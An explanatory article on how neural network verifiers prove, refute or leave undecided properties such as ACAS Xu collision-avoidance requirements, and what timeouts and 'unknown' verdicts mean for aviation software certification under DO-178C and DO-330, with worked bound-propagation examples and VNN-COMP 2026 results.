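# Timeouts and undecided verdicts from neural network verifiers as certification evidence

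## Verifiers, their three verdicts, and what certification credit means

A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove or refute that a network has a given property over a whole set of inputs. Testing runs the network on one input at a time, so it can only sample that set. Engineers would therefore like to use verifiers' results as evidence when they ask an aviation authority to approve software that contains a network. But verifiers do not always deliver a result. Suppose an applicant (the company seeking approval) has trained a network for a collision-avoidance system and lists 1,000 properties it should have. The verifier proves 940 of them and refutes 10, and for each of those 10 it outputs an input on which the network breaks the property. For the other 50, it produces neither a proof nor such an input.

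The 50 undecided properties are 5% of the total, but that figure alone is not enough to judge what they mean for approval. All 50 may be true, and the verifier too imprecise or too slow to prove it. Or a few may be false in conditions that the aircraft will meet. An authority could treat them as failures, or as properties the applicant still has to resolve by other means. Which is reasonable depends partly on how verifiers work and partly on what the applicant wanted the proofs for.

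### Networks, properties and the ACAS Xu benchmark

These networks compute their outputs layer by layer. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant, and applies a fixed function to the total. The usual function in this field is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = \max(0, x)$, which leaves a positive total unchanged and turns a negative one into 0. Training chooses the weights and constants. If every ReLU stayed either on or off across the inputs of interest, the network would be a linear function there and checking it would take little computation. Usually many ReLUs switch, and $n$ switching ReLUs allow up to $2^n$ combinations of states.

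Much of the literature tests verifiers on one family of small networks, built for the collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu. The system is for unmanned aircraft and is related to the one that large commercial aircraft must already carry. The developers of ACAS Xu worked mainly with a lookup table that maps sensor readings to advisories, but the table takes up more than 2 GB, which is a concern for certified avionics hardware. Researchers therefore trained 45 prototype networks to replace the table. Together they need less than 3 MB. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) tested a new verifier on these networks, and they have stayed in use ever since. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) still lists an ACAS Xu benchmark among those the competing tools attempted.

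Each ACAS Xu network takes five inputs: the distance to the intruding aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It returns a score for each of five advisories, and the system selects the one with the lowest score. The advisories are "clear of conflict" and a weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turn to the left or right. Two other quantities, the previous advisory and the time left before the aircraft lose vertical separation, determine which of the 45 networks runs. Every network has 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers, which is small by present standards.

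A property pairs a condition on the inputs with a condition on the outputs. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, write the verification problem for a network $f$ as deciding whether

$$\forall x:\; P(x) \Rightarrow Q(f(x)),$$

where $P$ picks out the input region and $Q$ the acceptable outputs. A counterexample is an $x$ that satisfies $P$ while $f(x)$ fails $Q$. Verifiers commonly work on the negated question. They search for a counterexample, and they report that the property holds once they have shown that none exists. This has a confusing consequence for anyone reading a tool's log: "unsat" (no counterexample can exist) is the good answer, and "sat" means that the property is false.

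Properties differ a good deal in how much ground they cover. ACAS Xu's Property 3 requires that the network never advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft. Its input region is a range for each of the five measurements, so one proof covers a whole stretch of operating conditions. Such a property is global. A local property concerns the neighbourhood of a single test point. The standard example is local robustness, which Katz and colleagues define at a point $x$ as follows: for every $x'$ whose coordinates each differ from those of $x$ by at most $\delta$, the network assigns the same label to $x'$ as to $x$. (They keep the phrase "global robustness" for something more demanding, that any two nearby inputs anywhere produce similar outputs. Checking it takes two copies of the network side by side, and they managed it only on small networks.)

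A thousand local proofs cover only a thousand small boxes, not the space between them. Global proofs cover more but tend to take longer, and local proofs also take longer as the box grows. At one of the five ACAS Xu points that Katz and colleagues tried, proving robustness took 6 seconds for $\delta = 0.01$ and 14,560 seconds, about four hours, for $\delta = 0.1$.

That is why the field counts in instances. For the competition, Ladner and colleagues define an instance as the combination of a network, a property and a time limit. The same property with a longer limit is a new instance and may well get a different verdict.

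### Sound, complete and undecided

A verifier is sound if it never reports that a property holds when it does not. It is complete if, given unlimited time and memory, it always reaches a proof or a counterexample. Neither implies the other. A program that answered "undecided" to every question would be sound but useless. So when an applicant shows that a verifier is sound, the authority has reason to trust the 940 proofs but still doesn't know how many properties will end up without a proof.

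A sound but incomplete verifier needs a third verdict, "unknown". Most fast verifiers compute an upper bound on the network's output over the region. Suppose the property is that the output stays below 10. If the bound is 9, the property is proved. If the bound is 12, the true maximum could be 8, which satisfies the property, or 11, which violates it, because the shortcuts that make the bound quick to compute also push it up. The verifier then can't soundly report "holds", and it can't report "violated" without an actual input that breaks the property, so it reports "unknown". The online guide *Soundness and Completeness* lists "unknown means unsafe" first among the common misconceptions about such tools.

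Complete verifiers also need the third verdict, because they can run out of time. Katz and colleagues proved that the Reluplex procedure is sound and complete, but also that the problem it solves is NP-complete, so no algorithm is likely to be fast on every case. Trying each on/off combination of 300 ReLUs would mean checking about $2 \times 10^{90}$ cases. Reluplex avoids nearly all of that work (after it had split on about a tenth of the ReLUs, the rest often needed no splitting), but what remains can still exceed the time limit, and the verdict is then "timeout". Both "unknown" and "timeout" count as undecided here, as does any other ending without a proof or a valid counterexample.

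The original ACAS Xu experiments produced all three verdicts. Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, some on one network and some on dozens, for a total of 171 network-property pairs. Reluplex proved the property for 130 pairs, refuted it for 36 and timed out on 5.

Thirty-five of the refutations concerned a single property, that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-scoring advisory when the intruder is distant and much slower. The behaviour proved acceptable on examination, since the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, and the property was too strict. The remaining refutation exposed a real disagreement with the lookup table, which simulations had also shown, and the plan was to retrain the network. In both cases the engineers had a concrete input to examine and could decide how to respond. The five timeouts gave them no such input. Four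 concerned a property whose 41 successful proofs had taken an average of 2.7 hours each. The fifth concerned the claim that one network never advises a strong turn when vertical separation is large, and Katz and colleagues could report only that the large input region and the particular network had made it difficult to check.

The competition's scoring reflects the same ordering of outcomes. Ladner and colleagues award 10 points for a correct proof or a correct counterexample and 0 for a timeout, a crash or an "unknown", and they deduct 150 for a wrong answer. One false claim cancels fifteen correct ones, so a tool's developers do better to have it return "unknown" than guess. That seems the right incentive for safety work too. But the scheme gives every kind of undecided verdict the same score, which is fine for a ranking but doesn't help an applicant decide what to do next.

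The organisers also treat the two decided verdicts differently. When tools disagree, the burden of evidence falls on the tool that reports a violation, because anyone can check its counterexample by running the network on it. A proof has no check that simple. This difference matters in certification, where much depends on whether somebody has verified a tool's output.

### Certification credit and tool qualification

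Certification credit is an authority's acceptance that an activity, or a tool's output, satisfies a certification objective. For airborne software, the objectives come from DO-178C, which the standards body RTCA issued in December 2011. DO-178C grades software from Level E, where a fault has no effect on safety, to Level A, where a fault could be catastrophic. No objectives apply at Level E, while *Are You Qualified For This Position?* (Cofer, 2015) counts 71 at Level A. *AMC 20-115D* (2017), guidance on airborne software from the European aviation regulator EASA, accepts DO-178C as one way, though not the only way, to comply with European airworthiness rules. EASA expects applicants who use DO-178C to satisfy every objective for their software's level.

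Credit therefore applies to objectives. The applicant chose to divide the work into 1,000 properties, so proving 94% of them does not obviously earn 94% of the credit.

DO-333, the formal methods supplement to DO-178C, lets applicants earn credit for mathematical proof without justifying it as an alternative method (Wagner, Cofer and colleagues, *Formal Methods Tool Qualification*, 2017). According to Cofer, it requires the underlying method to be sound, which is typically shown with peer-reviewed papers, and leaves the soundness of the actual program to tool qualification. Reluplex shows why a soundness proof for the method may not carry over to the program. The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but the program used floating-point numbers for speed, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their safeguards against rounding error do not guarantee soundness.

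Tool qualification is how an applicant obtains credit for using a tool on a particular project. An applicant has to qualify a tool if it eliminates, reduces or automates a process that DO-178C requires and nobody verifies the tool's output. *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), an informational paper from the Forum for Aeronautical Software, a user group of RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE, describes the exceptions. A tool needs no qualification if it isn't used to help meet an objective, so an applicant can use any verifier to look for faults during training. A tool also needs no qualification if someone independently verifies its output, including the activity that the tool took over.

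The 10 counterexamples easily pass that second test, but the 940 proofs pass only if the verifier also writes out each proof in a form that a separate, simpler program can check. Wagner and colleagues looked into qualifying such a checker instead of a model checker, an older kind of formal tool for conventional designs. Experience with qualification is limited even for these older tools. NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330* notes that formal tools had rarely been qualified, which is why the agency commissioned a simulated qualification.

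DO-330 sets out how to qualify a tool at one of five tool qualification levels, from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5. The number of objectives falls from 76 at TQL-1 to 14 at TQL-5. TQL-5 treats the tool as a black box and requires no evidence of how its developers built it.

In the tool operational requirements (TOR), the user states what the tool must do. Pothon (2013), in *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document*, describes two checks on the TOR: a review of whether the requirements are complete and relevant to the credit claimed, and tests of whether the tool meets the user's needs in the environment where it will run. At TQL-5, the expected evidence is a set of test cases showing that the tool complies with its TOR. If the TOR doesn't cover undecided verdicts, those tests won't check how the tool handles them, and little else in the package would catch a script that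 records a timeout as "no violation found".

The required tool qualification level (TQL) depends on the software's level and on three criteria in DO-178C. Criterion 1 covers tools whose output becomes part of the airborne software, so it doesn't apply to a verifier. Criterion 3 covers tools that automate a verification activity and could fail to detect an error, when the applicant claims credit only for what the tool checks. A verifier that only analyzes the 1,000 properties falls under Criterion 3, which requires TQL-5 at every software level.

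Criterion 2 covers the same kind of tool when the applicant also uses its output to justify dropping or reducing another verification or development activity. For example, earlier certification work on collision avoidance relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters. An applicant who cited the proofs as a reason to simulate fewer encounters would need TQL-4 for software at Level A or B, and TQL-5 at Level C or D.

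Under criterion 3, the applicant still has to analyze the 50 undecided properties, and everyone can see which ones they are. Under criterion 2, the applicant may have cut simulation across the whole operating range based on proofs that cover only part of it, and some of the encounters it no longer simulates could have provided its only evidence about those 50 properties.

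## Why bound propagation can fail to decide a true property

Any of the applicant's 50 undecided properties may be true. A network with one input and two ReLUs is enough to show how a verifier can fail to prove a true property. Call the two ReLUs $a$ and $b$, and let the network compute their difference:

$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(x), \qquad b = \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.5), \qquad y = a - b, \qquad -1 \le x \le 1.$$

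Below $x = 0$ both ReLUs are off and $y = 0$. Between 0 and 0.5 only $a$ is on, so $y = x$. Above 0.5 both are on and their increases cancel, so $y$ stays at 0.5. The true maximum of $y$ is therefore 0.5, and the property $y \le 0.6$ holds with a margin of 0.1.

A graph can show whether $y$ stays at or below 0.6 when the network has one input, but not when it has hundreds. The verifier instead computes an upper bound on $y$ over the whole input region. This proves the property only if the bound is 0.6 or less.

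### Intervals and straight lines

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, computes lower and upper bounds for each neuron, layer by layer. Since $x$ lies in $[-1, 1]$, $a$ lies in $[0, 1]$. The input to $b$ lies in $[-1.5, 0.5]$, so $b$ lies in $[0, 0.5]$. Subtracting the smallest $b$ from the largest $a$ gives an upper bound of $1 - 0 = 1.0$, which is above 0.6, so the property stays undecided.

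Both of those ranges are exact. The error comes from combining them, because $a = 1$ requires $x = 1$, $b = 0$ requires $x \le 0.5$, and no input satisfies both. Intervals do not record that $a$ and $b$ depend on the same $x$. In a deep network this loss occurs at every layer, and each layer starts from ranges that are already too wide.

Linear bounds keep some of that record. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced a method called CROWN that encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. DeepPoly, another widely used method, does the same. Let $z$ be the total that enters a ReLU, and suppose the verifier already knows that $l \le z \le u$. If $l \ge 0$, the ReLU is always on and its output is exactly $z$. If $u \le 0$, it is always off and its output is exactly 0. The approximation concerns only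 the remaining ReLUs, those with $l < 0 < u$, which the literature calls unstable:

$$\alpha z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u - l}\,(z - l), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. The lower line passes through the origin and stays below the graph for any slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1.

CROWN starts at the output and works backwards, replacing each ReLU with one of its lines until only the network's inputs remain. To bound the output from above, it uses the upper line where a ReLU counts positively and the lower line where it counts negatively. Here $a$ counts positively, with $l = -1$ and $u = 1$, so $a \le (x + 1)/2$. And $b$ counts negatively, so $b \ge \alpha(x - 0.5)$. Together,

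$$y \;\le\; \frac{x + 1}{2} - \alpha\,(x - 0.5).$$

This is a straight line in $x$, so its maximum lies at one end of the range. CROWN chooses $\alpha$ by a fixed rule: $\alpha = 1$ if $u \ge |l|$, and $\alpha = 0$ otherwise. This minimizes the area between the lower line and the ReLU's graph. For $b$, $u = 0.5$ and $|l| = 1.5$, so $\alpha = 0$ and the bound becomes $(x + 1)/2$. Its maximum is 1.0, so CROWN does no better than intervals on this network.

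The method is fast, though. Its running time grows as $m^2 n^3$ for a network with $m$ layers of $n$ neurons, and Zhang and colleagues bounded networks of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. Because the method is a fixed calculation, it always finishes, so its undecided verdicts are "unknown" rather than "timeout", and a longer time limit wouldn't change them.

### Tuned slopes

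Since every $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, a verifier can search for the one that gives the tightest bound. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, did this with gradient steps, a method now known as α-CROWN. If the search stops early, the bound is still sound but looser than it could have been.

In the example, the maximum of the line over $[-1, 1]$ is $1 - 0.5\alpha$ when $\alpha \le 0.5$ and $1.5\alpha$ when $\alpha \ge 0.5$. This maximum is smallest at $\alpha = 0.5$, where it equals 0.75. That slope leaves five times as much area between the lower line and the graph of $b$ as CROWN's choice does, but it gives a lower maximum because it cancels the upward slope of the line for $a$. A rule that chooses each ReLU's slope from that ReLU alone cannot take this into account.

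The bound of 0.75 is still above 0.6, and further tuning cannot lower it because the values $x = 0.5$, $a = 0.75$, $b = 0$ satisfy every constraint the verifier has placed on the two ReLUs. At $x = 0.5$, the upper line allows $a$ to be as high as 0.75 and $b$ can be 0, but the network can never produce this combination because $a$ is actually 0.5.

One could also give these constraints to a linear-programming solver, which finds the exact maximum of a linear quantity under linear constraints. The usual version uses both natural lower lines ($0$ and $z$) together with the upper line, which confines each unstable ReLU to a triangle. It also returns 0.75 here. Xu and colleagues note that, in general, the best choice of slopes gives the same bound as the solver for the same ranges $[l, u]$. On deeper networks, tuned slopes can even give a tighter bound than a solver that uses precomputed ranges,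 because tuning also tightens the ranges.

### Branch and bound

A verifier that cannot prove the property over the whole region can split the region and try again. It picks an unstable ReLU and creates two subproblems, one with that ReLU on and one with it off. The ReLU is linear in each subproblem, so it needs no approximation. The verifier bounds both subproblems, sets aside any it proves, and splits the rest again. It has proved the property when no subproblems remain, and has refuted it if it finds a real violation.

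Suppose the verifier splits on $a$, which here means splitting at $x = 0$.

Where $x \le 0$, $a = 0$. The input to $b$ then lies in $[-1.5, -0.5]$, so $b$ is off too, and $y = 0$. The verifier doesn't need to split on $b$ in this half. *Learning to Split* (2025) attributes much of the speed of branch and bound to this effect, in which one split fixes the state of other ReLUs.

Where $x \ge 0$, $a = x$ exactly, and the input to $b$ lies in $[-0.5, 0.5]$. With $\alpha = 1$, which CROWN's fixed rule now also selects, the bound is $x - (x - 0.5) = 0.5$.

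The larger of the two upper bounds is 0.5, so $y \le 0.6$ is true everywhere. One split was enough because the bounds were linear. Interval bounds would still have given an upper bound of 1.0 on the half where $x \ge 0$. A verifier that used interval bounds and repeatedly halved the input range would need ten pieces to prove the same property.

Verifiers can split the ranges of the inputs or, as above, the states of the ReLUs. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) prefers ReLU splitting for networks with many inputs, because it works better on them. Which ReLU is split next also matters a good deal, because it determines how many subproblems follow. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) gives DeepPoly as an example of the bounding step and adds a heuristic that ranks the ReLUs. *Learning to Split* trains such a heuristic by reinforcement learning.

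A split helps only if the bounding method makes use of it. Suppose the verifier had split on $b$ instead, and take the half where $b$ is off, which means $x \le 0.5$. There $y = a \le (x + 1)/2$. Plain CROWN has no way to include the condition $x \le 0.5$, so it maximizes over the full range and gets 1.0, at $x = 1$, an input outside this half. (With a single input the verifier could simply shorten the range. But a ReLU deep in a network depends on many inputs at once, and its on/off condition doesn't correspond to a shorter range for any one of them.)

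Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, solved this by adding the condition to the bound with a multiplier $\beta$:

$$y \;\le\; \frac{x + 1}{2} + \beta\,(0.5 - x), \qquad \beta \ge 0.$$

Inside this half, $0.5 - x$ is never negative, so the new term never lowers the right-hand side and the bound stays valid. Outside this half, the term lowers the right-hand side. At $\beta = 0.5$, the $x$ terms cancel and the bound drops from 1.0 to 0.75. The verifier can then recompute the range of the input to $a$ in the same way, which shrinks it to $[-1, 0.5]$. This tightens the upper line for $a$ and lowers the bound to 0.5.

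The multipliers also deal with a less obvious cause of undecided verdicts, which is that some combinations of splits describe no input. For example, $a$ off and $b$ on would require $x \le 0$ and $x \ge 0.5$. In that subproblem plain CROWN computes $y = 0 - (x - 0.5)$, with a maximum of 1.5 over the full range. No ReLU is left to split, so the verifier can never close the subproblem, and a true property stays undecided however long the tool runs. Xu and colleagues pointed out that some earlier work had assumed that branch and bound was complete without handling such cases. Their verifier called a linear-programming solver to detect them. β-CROWN needs no solver for this, because increasing the multipliers in an empty subproblem lowers the bound without limit, which could not happen if even one input satisfied the conditions. Wang and colleagues proved that branch and bound with β-CROWN is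 sound and complete.

One experiment with β-CROWN used 200 pictures of handwritten digits to check whether changing each pixel's value by up to 0.3 could alter an image classifier's label. CROWN alone proved that the label could not change for 2 of the pictures, while branch and bound with β-CROWN proved this for 141. CROWN therefore left at least 139 true properties undecided. There were 153 pictures that the classifier labeled correctly and for which a search found no counterexample, so 12 pictures ended with neither a proof nor a counterexample.

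According to Ladner and colleagues, the verifier that won the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN, still uses these methods, combining CROWN bounds, tuned slopes and β multipliers with branch and bound and several later additions.

### The same verdict for a false property

A different property, $y \le 0.45$, is false because $y$ reaches 0.5. But the bounds depend only on the network and the region, so they do not change.

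| Method | Upper bound on $y$ | $y \le 0.6$ (true) | $y \le 0.45$ (false) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 1.0 | undecided | undecided |
| CROWN, fixed slopes | 1.0 | undecided | undecided |
| Tuned slopes | 0.75 | undecided | undecided |
| Tuned slopes, split on $a$ | 0.5 | proved | undecided |
| Tuned slopes, split on $a$ and $b$ | 0.5 | proved | refuted |

Before splitting, the verifier returns the same verdict for both properties, based on the same bound of 0.75. An engineer who sees only that verdict cannot tell which property is false. Splitting on both ReLUs shows which one is false, because the network is then exactly linear in each piece. An actual input, such as $x = 0.5$, attains the bound of 0.5, and the verifier can report that input as a counterexample.

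Verifiers usually also search for counterexamples directly, without waiting for the splitting to get that far, and here a direct search would probably succeed. Every $x$ above 0.45 violates the property, and these values make up 27.5% of the range, so ten random inputs would include at least one violation about 96% of the time. A more common method follows the gradient, moving the input in the direction that raises $y$. If it starts anywhere between 0 and 0.45, it reaches a violation. If it starts below 0, where both ReLUs are off and $y$ is flat, the gradient is zero and the input doesn't move. Practical tools restart from many points, but in a network with thousands of inputs the violations may occupy a tiny part of the region, and every restart can miss them. A failed search is therefore some evidence that the property is true, as passing tests are, but it doesn't change the verdict.

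A search can also return an input that may or may not violate the property. Computers round numbers when they run networks, so an output very close to the limit may fall on different sides of it in different programs. Ladner and colleagues tightened the competition's rules for this reason in 2026. A counterexample now refutes a rival tool's proof only if the input meets the input condition exactly and the output, recomputed in a fixed reference program, breaks the property with no tolerance. If the output qualifies only within a tolerance of $10^{-4}$, the tool still scores its points, but the counterexample does not refute a proof. An applicant needs a similar rule, since otherwise the same input could count as a refutation on one computer but not on another.

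### The limit on convex relaxations

The verifier could not improve on the bound of 0.75 while it treated $a$ and $b$ separately. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) investigated how much this restriction matters in practice in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*. They showed that the fast verifiers of the time, including interval methods, CROWN and DeepPoly, all replace each activation function separately with a convex region that contains it. (A region is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points.) For a ReLU the tightest such region is the triangle, so no verifier of this kind can compute a tighter bound than one that uses the triangle for every ReLU.

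They then computed that limit exactly on a range of image classifiers, which took more than 22 years of processor time. The limit was only slightly better than what an existing fast method achieved. The smallest perturbations an attack could find were still 1.5 to 5 times larger than those the optimal relaxation could rule out. Part of this gap might come from weak attacks, but comparisons with exact answers also indicated a gap. Better algorithms within the family would not remove most of the undecided verdicts.

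The later method in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) still handles one neuron at a time, but it relaxes each ReLU together with the weighted sum that feeds it. Its fast version beat the best result possible with triangles. That wouldn't help in the example, because each ReLU there has only one input and the triangle is already the tightest convex region.

Treating $a$ and $b$ together does help there. As $x$ goes from $-1$ to 1, the triple $(x, a, b)$ follows a path with corners at $(0, 0, 0)$ and $(0.5, 0.5, 0)$, ending at $(1, 1, 0.5)$. The smallest convex region around this path excludes the impossible combination $(0.5, 0.75, 0)$, and the largest value of $a - b$ inside it is 0.5. A relaxation that covers both neurons proves $y \le 0.6$ without splitting.

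It was natural to hope that covering enough neurons together would always give exact bounds. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, proved that it does not, and the current version of their paper has every proof formalized in Lean, a program that checks proofs. One of their constructions is small enough to follow by hand. Take an input $t$ in $[-1, 1]$ and let the first layer output $p = t + 1$ and $q = \mathrm{ReLU}(t)$. As $t$ increases, the point $(p, q)$ moves from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 0)$, turns, and ends at $(2, 1)$. Any convex region that contains this bent path also contains the straight line between its ends, and so it contains $(1, 0.5)$, which no input produces. Now let the next layers compute

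$$2T\,\bigl(|p - 1| + |q - 0.5|\bigr)$$

for some positive number $T$. (Two ReLUs are enough to compute an absolute value.) On the real path this is never less than $T$. At the impossible point it is 0. A relaxation that proceeds layer by layer has no means of removing that point later on, so its lower bound is at most 0 while the true minimum is $T$. The error can be as large as one likes, even if the relaxation treats all the neurons in each layer jointly and optimally.

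Mao and colleagues showed that relaxing several layers at once can still leave an arbitrarily large error on some networks, for any fixed fraction of the layers below 100%. They also extended the result on absolute error to other common activation functions, such as the sigmoid. A relaxation that covers every layer is exact, but computing it is as hard as solving the original verification problem.

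These results hold for some networks and don't predict how loose the bounds will be on a particular one. They do show that no verifier can decide every case by convex relaxation alone. In practice, then, tighter relaxations are used to reduce the amount of splitting. Mao and colleagues compared two versions of branch and bound that run until their bounds are exact. In the worst case, the version with the best layer-by-layer relaxation never needs more subproblems than the version that relaxes each neuron separately, and in one example it needs exponentially fewer, but each subproblem takes much longer to bound.

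Current tools compromise between speed and precision. MN-BaB, one of eight complete verifiers compared in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification* (König, 2025), adds multi-neuron constraints to fast linear bounds. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) uses subproblems that the run has already dealt with to derive extra constraints linking several neurons, and α,β-CROWN now includes this technique.

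### Why splitting can take exponential time

Verifiers have to split because of the limit on relaxations, and the splitting may not finish because exact verification is NP-complete. The NP-completeness proof that accompanied Reluplex had gaps, which Sälzer and Lange repaired in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022). The original proof assumed that if a violating input exists, one can be written compactly enough to check quickly. Sälzer and Lange guess the on/off state of every ReLU rather than the input. Once those states are fixed, the network is linear, and linear programming can find a violating input, or show that none exists for those states, in polynomial time.

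This makes true properties harder to decide in one respect, because a proof must exclude every combination of ReLU states, while a refutation needs only one suitable combination, which the verifier may find early. Bounds let the verifier exclude many combinations at once, but in the worst case the number of subproblems still grows exponentially with the number of unstable ReLUs.

The two limits can occur separately. Sälzer and Lange showed that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and a single output. They separately showed the same for networks whose weights and constants are limited to zero, one negative value and one positive value. Given enough resources, a multi-neuron relaxation can be exact for one-hidden-layer networks, so the relaxation barrier is absent there, but the computation can still take too long. The construction with $p$ and $q$ is the reverse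 case. No layer-by-layer relaxation is exact for it, but it has only six ReLUs, and a few splits settle it at once. An applicant's next step on an undecided property depends on which limit applies. If the tool made a single pass of bound propagation, a few splits may be all it needs. If it ran for hours and was still producing new subproblems, doubling the time limit may achieve little.

Recent theory offers no easy way around the hardness. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves that simple enumeration is essentially optimal in how its running time grows with the number of inputs. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) establishes that the difficulty does not depend on precisely chosen weights. All of these results concern worst cases, and real networks are often much easier. In a benchmark of 100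 properties for one image classifier, the best version of β-CROWN that Wang and colleagues tested left only 3 undecided after an hour each.

### What an undecided run still yields

Suppose the verifier is checking $y \le 0.45$ and runs out of time just after splitting on $a$. The verdict is "timeout", but the run has established two things.

The run has proved that $y \le 0.5$ over the whole region, because the bound is 0 in the half where $x \le 0$ and 0.5 in the other half. Wang and colleagues deliberately use their complete verifier this way, stopping it early and keeping the bound it has reached. This bound is weaker than the 0.45 the engineers asked for, but if the 0.45 came from a requirement with some margin, they may find 0.5 acceptable and have a proof they can use.

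The run also has a list of open subproblems, here only the half where $x \ge 0$. If the property is false, every violation lies in one of them, so further verification, testing or simulation can skip the rest of the region. With ReLU splits, the list is harder to use than this example suggests, because each entry is a set of on/off conditions on units inside the network, which an engineer can't easily translate into distances or speeds. Splits on the inputs give ranges that people can read directly. A tool may discard the list when it stops, unless its operational requirements include reporting the open subproblems.

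A single pass of bound propagation also produces a valid bound, 0.75 with tuned slopes, but it yields less information. It does not split the region, so the entire region remains the only open subproblem.

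## Time and memory limits, and how often verifiers leave cases undecided

Besides loose bounds, a verifier can leave a case undecided because it reaches its time limit or runs out of memory. The network may also contain an operation that the tool doesn't support, rounding errors may spoil the calculation, or the program may crash. Rerunning the case with more time addresses only the time limit.

| Cause | Usual report | Does more time help? | What else may help |
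|---|---|---|---|
| Loose bounds, no splitting | "unknown" | No | Splitting, or a tighter relaxation |
| Time limit | "timeout" | Sometimes | A better algorithm or faster hardware |
| Memory limit | "out of memory" | No | More memory, or smaller batches |
| Unsupported operation | "unknown" or an error | No | Another tool, or a rewritten network |
| Numerical failure | "unknown", or a counterexample that fails when recomputed | No | Higher-precision arithmetic |
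| Crash | an error | No | Fixing the program |

### Which undecided verdicts more time can cure

SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool in the 2026 competition, is an example of the first cause. It searches for a counterexample, tries CROWN and then tuned slopes, and returns "unknown" if neither bound is tight enough. On the ACAS Xu benchmark, it proved 54 of the 139 properties that the leading tools proved. It left the other 85 undecided because it never splits the problem into smaller ones, so a longer time limit would not have helped. α,β-CROWN, which adds branch and bound to the same kinds of bounds, proved all 139.

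When a tool does split, the benefit of more time depends on how much splitting remains. If no subproblem closes early, each round of splitting doubles the number of subproblems. Raising the limit from 116 seconds to an hour gives the verifier 31 times as long, enough for about five more rounds. That would settle a property that needed three more rounds, but one that needed twenty would take nearly four years. This model is pessimistic because real runs close many subproblems along the way, but it explains why a slightly longer limit resolves some timeouts and no practical limit resolves others.

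Raising the time limit can turn a timeout into a memory failure, since a branch-and-bound tool has to store its open subproblems and the list may keep growing. The label in the log records only which limit the run reached first. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) reports that on one family of networks, the memory use of ESBMC, a verifier for C programs, rose with network size and then fell to almost nothing beyond about 6,000 parameters. The paper's explanation is that on the larger networks ESBMC ran out of time while still preparing the problem, before it reached the solving stage, which uses most of the memory. With a longer time limit, such a run might run out of memory instead.

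Unsupported operations are common because most tools cover only some kinds of network. Bright, for example, currently handles only fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLUs. SobolBox returns "unknown" for any network with more than 21,201 effective inputs, which excludes many image classifiers. An "unknown" caused by limits like these gives no information about whether the property holds.

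### What the 2026 competition allowed, and what it left undecided

In the competition, whoever proposes a benchmark sets the time limit for each instance, and the limits within one benchmark may total at most 6 hours. Benchmarks with more instances therefore get shorter limits. A set of 1,080 properties of small sentence classifiers allowed 20 seconds per property, while a set of 18 properties of a very large image classifier allowed an average of 20 minutes. Two benchmarks exceeded the cap, with totals of 15 and 11.5 hours. The rules on time and scoring were the same the year before, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

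Teams choose among three rented cloud machines of equal cost. Ten of the 13 tools ran on a machine with 32 virtual processors, 128 GB of memory and a 24 GB graphics processor. The other three used one with 64 virtual processors, 256 GB of memory and no graphics processor. A correct verdict earns the same score at any point within the time limit.

The main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances. Ladner and colleagues report how many correct proofs, correct counterexamples and penalized answers each tool gave, and subtracting these from the total gives the number of instances the tool left undecided.

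| Tool | Proved | Refuted | Penalized | Undecided | Share of 3,373 instances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 | 208 | 6.2% |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 | 265 | 7.9% |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 | 694 | 20.6% |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 94 | 642 | 19.0% |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 14 | 1,808 | 53.6% |

Penalized answers include false claims and missing or invalid counterexamples. NeuralSAT left fewer instances undecided than PyRAT, but 94 of its answers were penalized, so its lower undecided share doesn't make it the better source of evidence. Vibecheck, which placed second, received no penalties. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding assistant.

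The published results do not separate timeouts from crashes and "unknown" verdicts. Most of α,β-CROWN's 208 undecided cases are probably timeouts, since it is a complete verifier on ReLU networks.

Those 208 cases are also unevenly spread. α,β-CROWN decided every case in 14 of the 24 benchmarks, and 190 of the 208 undecided cases came from five image classification benchmarks. It also decided all 1,080 sentence-classifier properties, which make up almost a third of the track. Without them, its undecided share would be 9.1%.

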